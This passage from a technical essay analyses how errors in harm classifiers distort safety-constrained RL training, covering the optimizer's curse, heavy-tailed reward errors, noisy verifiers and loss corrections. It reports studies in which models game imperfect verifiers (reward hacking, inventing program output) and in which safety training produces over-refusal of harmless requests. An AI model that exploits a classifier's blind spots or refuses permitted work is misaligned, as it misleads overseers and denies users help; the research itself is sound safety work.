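In the dietary study, the predicted logarithm of potassium intake had a variance of 0.0239, and the residuals had a variance of 0.0682. The factor w is √(0.0921/0.0239), or 1.96, so the uncorrected predictions had about half the true spread. In the normal example, w is 1.29 and the quantile rises from 1.80 to 2.33.

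Stretching assumes that the distributions of true harm and of the scores have the same shape. For the partly informed classifier, w is 1.82, and stretching raises the 0.99 quantile from 0.4 to only 0.71, although it should be 1. The uninformative classifier's scores have no spread, so stretching doesn't change them.

Adding residuals avoids this assumption. The developer records the difference H − S for each labelled response. For each unlabelled response, the developer then picks one of these differences at random from labelled responses with similar scores and adds it to the response's score. For the uninformative classifier, about 3% of the differences are +0.97 and the others −0.03, so the results are 1s and 0s in the right proportions. This method requires labelled responses that resemble the policy's unlabelled ones at each score, and enough labels to include the rare large errors.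 If 0.5% of low-scoring responses are actually severe, a sample of 200 labels from that group has a 37% chance of containing none.

Some corrections for shrinkage are unsuitable for tails because they are designed to correct averages. One example is the linear correction that Pettersson and colleagues developed for wealth maps used to measure the effects of aid programmes. It fits the line S = kH + m on held-out labels and replaces each score with (S − m)/k. If the relation is linear and the errors are unrelated to the programme, this removes the bias from differences between group means. But it also divides the noise by k, which turns a best guess into a noisy score. In the normal example, the correction raises the quantile from 1.80 to 3.00.

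Their other method uses Tweedie's formula, which calculates the average true value at each score from the slope of the score density. This average is again a best guess. In the normal example, applying the formula to the whole population returns the original scores unchanged.

| 0.99 quantile | Normal example | Partly informed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.33 | 1 |
| Best-guess scores | 1.80 | 0.4 |
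| Linear correction | 3.00 | 1.26 |
| Tweedie's formula | 1.80 | no density |
| Moment reconstruction | 2.33 | 0.71 |
| Pooling, imputation or added residuals | 2.33 | 1 |

These values assume unlimited data and correct predictive distributions.

A developer could also change how the classifier learns. Pettersson and colleagues describe a method by Ratledge and colleagues that divides the training examples into fifths by their true value and penalizes the largest of the five average errors. Training a severity classifier this way would discourage it from underestimating the severity of the worst fifth of responses. It might not help with the worst 1%, because opposite errors on milder responses in the same fifth could cancel out the errors on the worst ones.

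### What distributional reward models measure

Several recent reward models output a distribution for each response, but it is often not the distribution that these corrections need. In the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), the spread represents hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is absent from the model's input, such as who the annotator was. One version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and fits them so that the probability of people preferring response a to response b is

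Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

More data does not remove the spread, because the spread reflects disagreement rather than a shortage of evidence. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested them on pairs of safe and harmful replies to jailbreak prompts. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. A DPL model did so in 32.1% of pairs when ranking by the mean of each reply's distribution, but in only 13.4% when ranking by the 0.01 quantile.

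Disagreement between annotators is not the same as uncertainty about true harm. Annotators may disagree about a rude joke that careful labelling would place firmly at severity 1, and they may all rate a dangerous recipe as safe because none of them recognizes the danger. Pooling DPL's distributions would estimate how a random annotator would judge a random response. This is the right target only if those judgments have the same distribution as true harm.

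*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different uncertainty, which arises when people have compared some behaviours much less often than others. Its method, Uncertainty-Aware Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (UA-PbRL), treats each comparison as a vote and represents the chance of winning one with a Beta distribution, which narrows as votes accumulate. Starting from a uniform prior, three wins in four comparisons give this chance a standard deviation of 0.18, and 300 wins in 400 give 0.02. The distribution guides a reward model that outputs a mean and variance for each step. The policy then maximizes the CVaR of its total reward, where the bad tail is the low end.

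In one simulated maze, the worst tenth of test runs spent an average of 187 steps in a risky area, compared with 451 under ordinary preference-based training. Xu and colleagues counted these steps directly, so the figures measure the tail of actual outcomes, not of estimated harm scores. But they had built the dataset so that routes through the risky area received fewer comparisons, which made uncertainty a good guide to danger. They also fine-tuned two language models on Safe RLHF data and report that the method reduced harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o on 280 test samples. They reason that harmful sentences are rare in training data and therefore uncertain. By that reasoning, unusual but harmless answers would also be uncertain, while a common type of harm would not be.

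With unlimited comparisons, this uncertainty about the reward would shrink towards zero even if the model still could not tell dangerous responses from harmless ones, so pooling UA-PbRL's distributions would not restore the variation that best guesses leave out.

Both methods guard against uncertainty in a single response's score, whereas RAD limits the distribution of point scores across a policy's responses. Combining the two can overcorrect. In the normal example, replacing each score with the 0.99 quantile of its predictive distribution adds 1.47 to every score. The 0.99 quantile across responses then becomes 3.27, which is 0.94 above the true value of 2.33.

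A model suited to pooling would learn to predict the whole distribution of trusted severity for each response. Labelling a new random sample of the policy's responses can test these predictions. If the distributions are right, about 1% of responses should have a trusted severity above their predicted 0.99 quantile. If 5% do, the predicted distributions are too narrow or too low in the upper tail.

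## How training changes the classifier's errors

The classifier's error rates can change during training even if the classifier stays fixed, so testing it on old responses gives little information about its errors on the current policy's responses. Each update makes low-scoring responses more probable. Some of these are harmless, but others score low only because the classifier underestimates their harm.

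### Selection on error

Suppose a policy generates 16 responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the lowest harm score. Suppose also that each score is the sum of true harm and classifier noise, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the lowest of 16 averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.5, below the mean. Harm and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of this drop, and the true harm of the chosen response averages only about 1.25 below the mean.

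Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if the estimate for every option is unbiased, the estimate for the option that looks best is too favourable on average, because an option is more likely to look best when the error is in its favour.

A tail limit selects less aggressively because it penalizes only the highest scores. Suppose training removes every response that scores above 2, about 8% of the total, and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

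| | Before selection | Lowest-scored of 16 | Scores above 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | −2.50 | −0.23 |
| Mean true harm | 0 | −1.25 | −0.11 |
| 0.99 quantile of scores | 3.29 | −0.95 | 1.92 |
| 0.99 quantile of true harm | 2.33 | 0.59 | 1.97 |

The noise makes the tail look worse than it is before selection, but better than it is after either kind of selection. With the cutoff at 2, the apparent quantile falls by 1.37 and the true one by 0.36. Every remaining response with a severity above 2 has a negative error, because otherwise its score would have exceeded 2 and training would have removed it. Independent noise cannot lower the CVaR, but that guarantee requires errors to average zero at every level of true harm. Selection breaks this condition, so a developer who relied on a passed test before training can no longer do so afterwards.

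Best-guess scores stay more accurate on average when they are used to choose responses. Choosing by score alone does not change the average severity at each score, so the expected harm of the chosen response still equals its score. However, the scores understate the tail by more than before. In the earlier example, where the score explains 60% of the variance in severity, keeping the lowest-scored of 16 responses lowers the 0.99 quantile of the scores from 1.80 to −0.52 and that of true harm from 2.33 to about 0.35. The gap widens from 0.53 to about 0.87 because selection narrows the spread of the scores but does not reduce the variation in severity that they miss.

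Real harm also has a minimum, unlike a normal distribution. If all 16 responses are harmless and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is still 1.77 below the true severity on average, entirely because of error. Once a policy is mostly harmless, further reductions in its scores are therefore very weak evidence that harm has fallen.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In RLHF, the optimizer's curse appears as reward over-optimization. Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that a policy's true performance begins to fall if training on a learned reward takes it too far from the starting model. Developers usually respond by penalizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output distributions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and finds that whether this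 penalty is enough depends on how often X takes extreme values.

An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function decays. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², purely because of error. A policy could raise the probability of rewards above some high level t from 1/t² to 1/t. Rewards above t average 2t, so the overall average rises by about 2 for any large t. The KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.006 at t = 1,000 and 0.00001 at t = 1,000,000. The policy therefore gains the same reward for almost no penalty, while its true value does not change. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, there are such policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

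With light-tailed errors, a large gain in reward requires a large divergence from the original policy. If the error is also independent of true value and true value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(U/β), where U is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, when the true value V and the error X are independent standard normal variables, the average of each rises by 1/β, so half of any gain in reward is a gain in true value. For harm, true value rises as severity falls, and severity can't fall below zero, so true value has an upper bound.

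Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for heavy tails. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were a smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but the tests measured rewards, not errors. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

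Their theorems concern average reward, so they carry over most directly to a limit on the average harm score. If one response in a thousand is mistakenly scored −3,000, the average falls to −3 even if all the others score 0. A CVaR limit avoids this problem because the term (S − η)₊ is zero for every score below η, however low. But a harmful response can still escape the limit if the classifier scores it below the tail.

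### Why measured error rates go stale

Suppose a policy writes 100,000 responses, of which 15,000 are harmful. Of the harmful responses, 13,500 are bluntly worded and 1,500 are disguised in innocent language. The classifier catches 95% of the blunt ones and 30% of the disguised ones, so its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. A developer measures exactly this value before training.

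Training penalizes blunt responses about three times as often, so they disappear faster. The table assumes that harmless responses replace them and that there are no false alarms. The estimate in the fifth column is the number of flags divided by the old sensitivity of 0.885, which is the Rogan-Gladen correction when there are no false alarms.

| Blunt | Disguised | Flags | Actual sensitivity | Estimated harm rate | True harm rate |
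|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,500 | 1,500 | 13,275 | 0.885 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 1,350 | 1,500 | 1,733 | 0.61 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 1,500 | 450 | 0.30 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

In the last row, the correction understates the harm rate by a factor of 0.885/0.30, or almost three. The policy appears to be well below a 1% limit, but its true rate is 1.5%. The classifier's overall sensitivity fell only because training removed the harmful responses it was good at catching.

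Even 0.30 may be optimistic. A classifier normally gives the same score each time it reads the same text, so training could remove only the responses it flags. The classifier originally misses 675 blunt responses and 1,050 disguised ones. If only these remained, it would flag nothing, so its sensitivity and the corrected estimate would both be zero, although the true rate would be 1.7%. Suppressing a flagged response usually makes similar unflagged ones less probable too, because a language model generalizes between similar responses. How much this helps depends on how closely the missed responses resemble the caught ones.

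False alarms become rarer in the same way, which distorts the correction further. Suppose the classifier flagged 2% of harmless responses before training and flags 1% of them afterwards. With the 1,500 disguised responses still present, it flags 450 harmful responses and 985 harmless ones, for a flag rate of 1.4%. Correcting this rate with the old error rates gives an estimated harm rate of −0.65%. A developer who replaced the negative estimate with zero would conclude that the policy was harmless.

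These figures follow from assumed error rates. The closest experiments on how training changes error rates come from mathematics and programming, where researchers can check the answers.

### Training with noisy verifiers

In those fields, a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and training rewards the accepted ones. Wrongly accepting an answer corresponds to missing a harmful response, and wrongly rejecting one corresponds to a false alarm.

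Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of bad answers changes when the verifier errs at random. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those with above-average reward. With p for the share of bad answers, η for the learning rate, σ for the standard deviation of the rewards and J for the Youden index,

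dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, bad answers gradually disappear, and if it is negative, they take over. If it is zero, there is no systematic change. Any verifier better than chance therefore leads to the same result as a perfect one, only more slowly. Experiments with artificial errors, using a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, showed the same boundary at J = 0.

When harm is rare, it matters how quickly training reduces the share of bad answers, p. If the verifier wrongly rejects some good answers, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/(Jt), where t is training time. Reaching 0.1% then takes about ten times as long as reaching 1%, and halving J roughly doubles the time needed.

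The classifier's error rates may change during training, as Rad and colleagues note, and the equation allows for this. A positive J at the start therefore does not guarantee success. In the example where training removes exactly the flagged responses, J is zero for the responses that remain, so according to the equation, progress stops while some of them are still harmful.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested errors that a model can learn to exploit. The researchers trained two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier. The researchers then made the verifier err at random or in a consistent pattern, and compared the results over 500 training steps.

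| Verifier error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy stops at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

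When the verifier accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, which left little signal for training. The two keywords had different effects because models that used "Certainly" mostly continued with sound arithmetic, while models that used "python" wrote code-like text and invented its output.

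To predict which patterns cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier to calculate how much better or worse than average the answers containing a pattern were. Patterns that were common at the start caused collapse if they went with worse answers, and usually caused a plateau if they went with better ones. A harm classifier's equivalent would be a phrase that lowers the score, such as a safety disclaimer. Rewarding disclaimers does limited damage if policies attach them mostly to mild responses, but it could make detailed dangerous instructions more common if policies attach disclaimers to those.

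The initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. Accepting near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, halved the range of wrongly accepted answers but led to worse results than accepting both, especially for the larger model. The one-sided error consistently pushed answers in one direction. A developer who chose between two harm classifiers by their sensitivity on a benchmark could likewise pick the one that leads to worse results in training.

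Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models still learned the exploitable pattern and the imperfect verifier still accepted almost all their wrong answers, but the models had learned to combine the pattern with correct arithmetic. A classifier can therefore have a high miss rate on bad responses even when the model produces few of them, so a developer has to measure harm itself to know whether the model is behaving well.

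Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested errors that were already present in a widely used set of programming tests, whereas Egashira and colleagues built theirs by hand. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks. One version used the original tests, about three per task, which accept some incorrect programs. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each version ran for 400 steps with each of five random seeds, and Zhang had fixed the main analyses in advance.

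The weak tests did little measurable damage. The model trained with strong tests solved 0.20 percentage points more new tasks than the model trained with weak tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The rate at which the weak tests rewarded wrong programs was close to its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow. Samples from the untrained model already contained the same wrong outputs, so the model seems to have kept its existing mistakes during training rather than learned new ways to exploit the tests. The rate also did not grow in two other model families.

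Zhang's experiment is the most natural of the three, and it makes collapse look less likely than Egashira and colleagues' results alone do. But the weak tests still overstated the model's success by 8.37 points. An effect of 0.75 points may be negligible for programming accuracy, but it would take up three quarters of a 1% limit on harm. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

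In all three studies, the task is to produce a correct program or sum, which is hard, so exploiting the verifier can be the easiest way to earn reward. With a harm limit, however, the policy can easily comply by refusing. The pressure towards missed harm comes from the separate reward for helpfulness, since a dangerous answer that the classifier misses may earn more than a refusal. None of the studies includes this second reward or a multiplier.

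### False alarms in the gradient

Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by acting mostly on harmless responses. The gradient of CVaR, which gives the direction in which a small change to the policy raises it fastest, is

∇CVaR = E[ (S − η)₊ · ∇log π(y | x) ] / (1 − τ)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and η is the quantile of the scores at level τ. Training moves against this gradient, so it makes each response in the tail less probable in proportion to how far its score exceeds η. It treats a harmless response with a high score the same way as a harmful response with that score.

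The share of this push that applies to harmful responses depends on how many remain. The table compares a limit on the flag rate of a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 to a limit on the CVaR of graded scores at τ = 0.99. The graded scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless responses and 3 for harmful ones.

| True harm rate | Share of flags on harmful responses | Share of CVaR gradient weight on harmful responses |
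|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 11% |

The training signal gets worse as training reduces harm. With graded scores, nearly all the pressure initially falls on harmful responses, but once harm is down to 0.05%, 89% falls on harmless ones. The gradient still discourages harm, because a harmful response is much more likely than a harmless one to be in the tail. But it also discourages features that the false alarms share, such as medical vocabulary or firm language in a refusal.

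With yes-or-no flags, the gradient can vanish. Once the flag rate exceeds 1%, small changes to the policy leave the CVaR at the 0.99 level at 1, so the multiplier can rise without giving training a direction to follow.

### Multiplier runaway

In the graded example, even a completely harmless policy would have a CVaR of 2.67. If the limit is 2, that policy still exceeds it by 0.67, and the multiplier λ rises until the policy changes its harmless responses enough to lower their scores.

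Under the update rule in Safe RLHF, this rise accelerates because λ grows by a larger percentage per update as it gets larger. With the published second-round settings and a constant violation of 2, λ grows from 0.5 to about 2 after 20 updates, 9 after 25 and 88 after 27. In a real run, the violation would normally shrink as the policy responded. If false alarms kept it from shrinking, helpfulness would soon have almost no weight compared with the harm score.

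Refusing is often the easiest response to that pressure, provided the classifier scores refusals as safe, which it may not. Pandit and colleagues examined 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy, and human reviewers confirmed at least 714 as safe. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 as safe, and reviewers agreed with 86 of these, so it wrongly flagged at least 88% of the safe responses. On XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, human reviewers counted 221 appropriate answers and 179 appropriate refusals from the policy. The cost model counted 18 and 14. Such a classifier would penalize the policy for both answering and refusing.

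Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival cost model, and their figures are hard to reconcile with the RAD experiments, in which a cost model trained on BeaverTails rated 93% of a Safe RLHF policy's responses safe. The prompts and cost models differed, but the contrast at least suggests that the false-alarm rate of this type of classifier can vary widely between settings.

### Over-refusal during safety training

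The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a Reflection language model with reinforcement learning on harmful, harmless and borderline requests, using a judge meant to penalize both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. During this stage, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later training stage mostly reversed the drop in compliance, raising it by 9.9%, but also lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4%. If the changes compound, the two stages together raised refusal of harmful requests by 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 1.6%.

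Models may over-refuse partly because training keeps pushing for safety after safety has stopped improving. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was rewarded for safe reasoning and safe answers on harmful prompts, and for helpfulness on ordinary ones. The safety of its answers levelled off early, but the reward for safe reasoning continued to dominate training. Both kinds of prompt shared one allowance for drift from the starting model, and as a result the model refused more harmless requests. Neither report measures how many refusals came from classifier errors, so they show that over-refusal accompanies safety training, but not that false alarms cause it.

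Developers already design training to limit this problem. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses different rewards for harmful and benign prompts, so that a response to a benign prompt cannot score well on safety alone. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) limits both the average probability of refusing benign requests and the average probability of giving harmful help. Its scorer evaluates only the response, because models asked to judge requests tend to flag benign ones, and a reward based on those judgments would encourage refusing everything.

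*Safety as a Budget* also caps both multipliers at 10, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the multiplier to a fixed range when it trains a small model with the Safe RLHF cost model. A cap stops the multiplier from growing without bound, but the constraint is then no longer guaranteed to hold. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, training favors any further violation whose added reward outweighs the penalty, whether the violation consists of false alarms or real harm.

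### Overcaution in games and robot control

Experiments outside language show what can happen when training weights cost too heavily. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft II while limiting casualties. The agents practised mostly in a learned simulator that predicted both reward and cost. The cost counted lost units. In most battles that ended with enemies still alive, it also counted the team's survivors. The results below are averages over three runs, with eight units on each side and a limit of zero.

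| Multiplier | Cost | Share of battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, about 0.5 at the end | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

When the cost multiplier is 1, the policy update gives cost and reward equal weight. At 5, the agents avoided combat, won nothing and incurred the maximum cost, because the rules assigned a cost for leaving enemies alive. A policy that refuses everything would be in the same position if the classifier flagged its refusals. However, the researchers chose the high multiplier in this case, and it did not result from errors in the cost signal.

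In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) varied the errors by corrupting different parts of a planner's information, and ran each version with five random seeds. The planner had to guide a simulated point to a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving the workspace. It sampled 1,200 candidate paths, selected those that best satisfied the constraints, and sampled again around them.

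| Information given to the planner | Closest distance to goal | Smallest clearance from the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Distances to the constraints with added noise | 3.94 | 1.00 |
| Constraint model trained on half of the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 |
| Exact distances, wrong model of its own movement | 0.23 | −0.27 |

With noisy constraint distances, the planner stayed safe but never reached its destination, probably in part because it judged each path by its worst point. If each of the eight planned positions received separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, the lowest reading would average 0.5 below a constant true clearance, so many safe paths would look unsafe. Independent noise similarly biases the tail of harm scores upward. Training the constraint model on half of the workspace also made the planner too cautious in the other half. Only errors in the planner's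 predictions of its own movement led to violations, which occurred in three of the five runs.

A policy in training learns from thousands of earlier scores, so it can move towards responses whose harm the classifier consistently underestimates, as the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments did. The planner in this study did not learn this way, so its results do not show that noisy constraints are generally safe.

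### A hazard the cost model cannot detect

Shmueli and Shperberg describe the extreme case of such an underestimate. An agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0 and an unsafe action with reward 1 and cost 1. The limit on cost is zero. The cost model never saw the hazard in its training data, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent maximizes

reward − λ × predicted cost

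which is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe action at any value of λ. It therefore always chooses the unsafe one. The multiplier in this example responds to the real cost, so it rises by the same amount after every step and never stops. It correctly registers the violation, but multiplying a predicted cost of zero by a larger number has no effect on the choice.

Failures in Safe RLHF and RAD would be harder to notice, because both methods use the same classifier scores to train the policy and update the multiplier. If the classifier missed the hazard, the measured violation would be zero and the multiplier would not rise. The runaway growth in the counterexample would occur only if a developer updated the multiplier with trusted labels while still training the policy with the classifier that misses the hazard.

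Learned cost models more often miss some of the cost than all of it. In 17 of 18 runs, Shmueli and Shperberg's simulator predicted less cost than the agents incurred, and in two settings the shortfall was about a third. In the StarCraft setting, very little of the shortfall came from the part of the model that assigns costs to situations. The evidence points to errors in predicting what would happen next, which a classifier doesn't have to do when it scores a finished response. Updating the multiplier with real costs instead of predicted ones lowered the average cost in the eight-unit battle from 2.49 to 2.05, but the difference is about one standard deviation between runs.

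Shmueli and Shperberg also prove a bound that makes the multiplier useful as a warning. If each update adds α times the real violation to λ and stops it from falling below zero, then after K updates

average real cost − limit ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (αK)

where λ_0 and λ_K are its first and last values. If λ grows more slowly than the number of updates, the average violation shrinks to zero or below. A multiplier that keeps growing in proportion to the number of updates gives no such assurance. When classifier scores drive it, false alarms alone can cause that growth. When trusted labels drive it, sustained growth means that the policy is still exceeding the limit on true harm.

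## Correcting the training signal and the limit

When false alarms keep a policy above its limit, the simplest remedy is to move the limit. A developer who wants a true harm rate of at most θ* can calculate the flag rate that corresponds to it and limit the flags to that value:

p* = (1 − Sp) + J·θ*

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, J is 0.88, so a 1% limit on the true rate becomes a limit of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 2.88%, on the flag rate. The policy with a true rate of 0.5% now passes because its flag rate is 2.44%, while a policy with a true rate of 1.5% has a flag rate of 3.32% and fails. The developer now requires the 0.9712 quantile of the flags to be 0, instead of the 0.99 quantile.

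The adjusted limit is correct only if the classifier's error rates stay the same during training, and they may change. If the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 1%, a policy with a true harm rate of 2.1% can meet the 2.88% limit on flags. If it rises to 3%, even a harmless policy exceeds the limit because 3% of its outputs are flagged.

Graded scores are harder to correct because the right adjustment depends on the policy as well as the classifier. In the earlier example, normal noise raised the 0.99 quantile by 0.27 before training. Adding 0.27 to a true limit of 1.5 gives a score limit of 1.77. But a policy whose true quantile is exactly 1.5 has less variable severity than the policy before training, so the same noise raises its quantile more, to 1.90. It would fail the adjusted limit despite meeting the true one.

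### An unbiased replacement for the flag

Instead of moving the limit, a developer can change the value that each response contributes. The aim is to find one number a for flagged responses and another number b for unflagged ones, so that harmful responses average 1 and harmless ones average 0:

Se·a + (1 − Se)·b = 1

(1 − Sp)·a + Sp·b = 0

The solution is a = Sp/J and b = −(1 − Sp)/J. With F = 1 for a flag and F = 0 otherwise, both values fit one formula:

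replacement = (F − (1 − Sp)) / J

For the same classifier, a flagged response counts as 1.114 and an unflagged one as −0.023. Harmful responses then average 0.9 × 1.114 − 0.1 × 0.023 = 1, and harmless ones average 0.02 × 1.114 − 0.98 × 0.023 = 0. Averaging these values over all of a policy's responses gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate of its harm rate.

This is a special case of a method that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013 for training classifiers on mislabelled data. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives the general formula. Let ℓ(y) be the loss when the true label is y, let y′ be the opposite label, and let e_y be the chance that a true y appears as y′. An example with recorded label y then gets the loss

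[ (1 − e_y′)·ℓ(y) − e_y·ℓ(y′) ] / (1 − e_y − e_y′)

The corrected loss equals, on average, the loss under the true label. Setting ℓ to 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless" gives the two replacement values. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is, as with −0.023. *Peer Loss Functions* calls the need to know the error rates the method's practical bottleneck.

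The replacement is unbiased but noisy. Its standard deviation for a harmless response is 0.16, so the average over a batch of 64 harmless responses has a standard error of 2 percentage points, twice a 1% limit. Weak classifiers give extreme values. With the error rates Hu measured for Llama-3.1-8B, a flagged response would count as 2.0 and an unflagged one as −11.3.

In training with a multiplier, replacing the flags and moving the limit lead to the same problem. If v is the replacement value,

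λ(E[v] − θ*) = (λ/J)(p − p*)

The two versions differ only in the size of the multiplier, which training adjusts anyway, so a developer who moves the limit gains little by also replacing the flags. If the weight on harm is fixed, however, replacing the flags matters, because a weight of 1 on raw flags amounts to a weight of only 0.88 on true harm.

### Using the replacement in CVaR

The replacement corrects averages, but not quantiles of the replaced values. In the main example, 2.44% of responses count as 1.114 and the rest as −0.023, so the 0.99 quantile is 1.114 when it should be 0. This error remains because the replacement does not change how many responses are in each group. The CVaR, which is the average of the top 1%, is also 1.114 when it should be 0.5.

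CVaR can still use the correction if the developer applies it before looking for the tail. The formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev contains an ordinary average, E[(H − η)₊], for each fixed threshold η. For yes-or-no harm and η between 0 and 1, that average is (1 − η)θ, and the mean of the replacement values estimates θ. In the main example, the expression to minimize is

η + (1 − η) × 0.005/0.01 = 0.5 + 0.5η

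Its minimum, at η = 0, is the correct CVaR of 0.5.

The same procedure works for several severity grades. In the earlier example with severities 0, 4 and 10, the penalty (H − η)₊ at η = 4 is 0 for harmless and moderate responses and 6 for severe ones. The developer chooses a replacement penalty for each grade the classifier can assign, so that the penalties average 0, 0 and 6 over responses of the three true grades. With the misclassification matrix from that example, the replacement penalties are −0.04, −1.53 and 10.77. Their average over the 100,000 responses is 0.03, so the CVaR is 4 + 0.03/0.01 = 7, the correct value.

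The developer has to repeat this for other values of η and take the minimum. Sampling error can make that minimum negative, which is impossible for a true CVaR of harm. In a yes-or-no example, a corrected harm rate of −0.07% gives a minimum of −0.07. It is therefore better to choose η using a separate large sample than a training batch.

### Noise-corrected policy gradients

Researchers have tested corrections of this kind mainly on the verifiers used in mathematics and programming. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and explains that the correction has less effect than one might expect because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which removes any constant. The rate of wrongly accepted answers therefore drops out, and the remaining signal is J times its correct size.

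With the harm classifier's error rates above, the training signal points in the right direction but is 12% too weak.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the signal then shrinks by the factor

J × (standard deviation of true rewards) / (standard deviation of noisy rewards)

This is much worse for rare harm, because false alarms account for most of the variation in the flags. With the same classifier, the factor is 0.78 when 5% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, 0.40 when 0.5% are, and 0.14 when 0.05% are.

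Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels a simple correction to the rewards. The correction replaces each flag with the flag minus a constant, divided by J, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives exactly the same signal as the raw flag. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the rewards and also change the divisor. They estimate the variance of the true rewards by subtracting the variance that classifier noise adds from the variance of the replaced rewards. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, replacing the rewards is enough.

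They tested the method with reward models whose error rates they first had to estimate. For the mathematics problems, they set aside a fifth of the training set and changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, which gave 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. The table shows accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Task and reward model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
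|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AceMath-7B | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| | | | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| | | | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Programming, RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23.3% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| | | | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |

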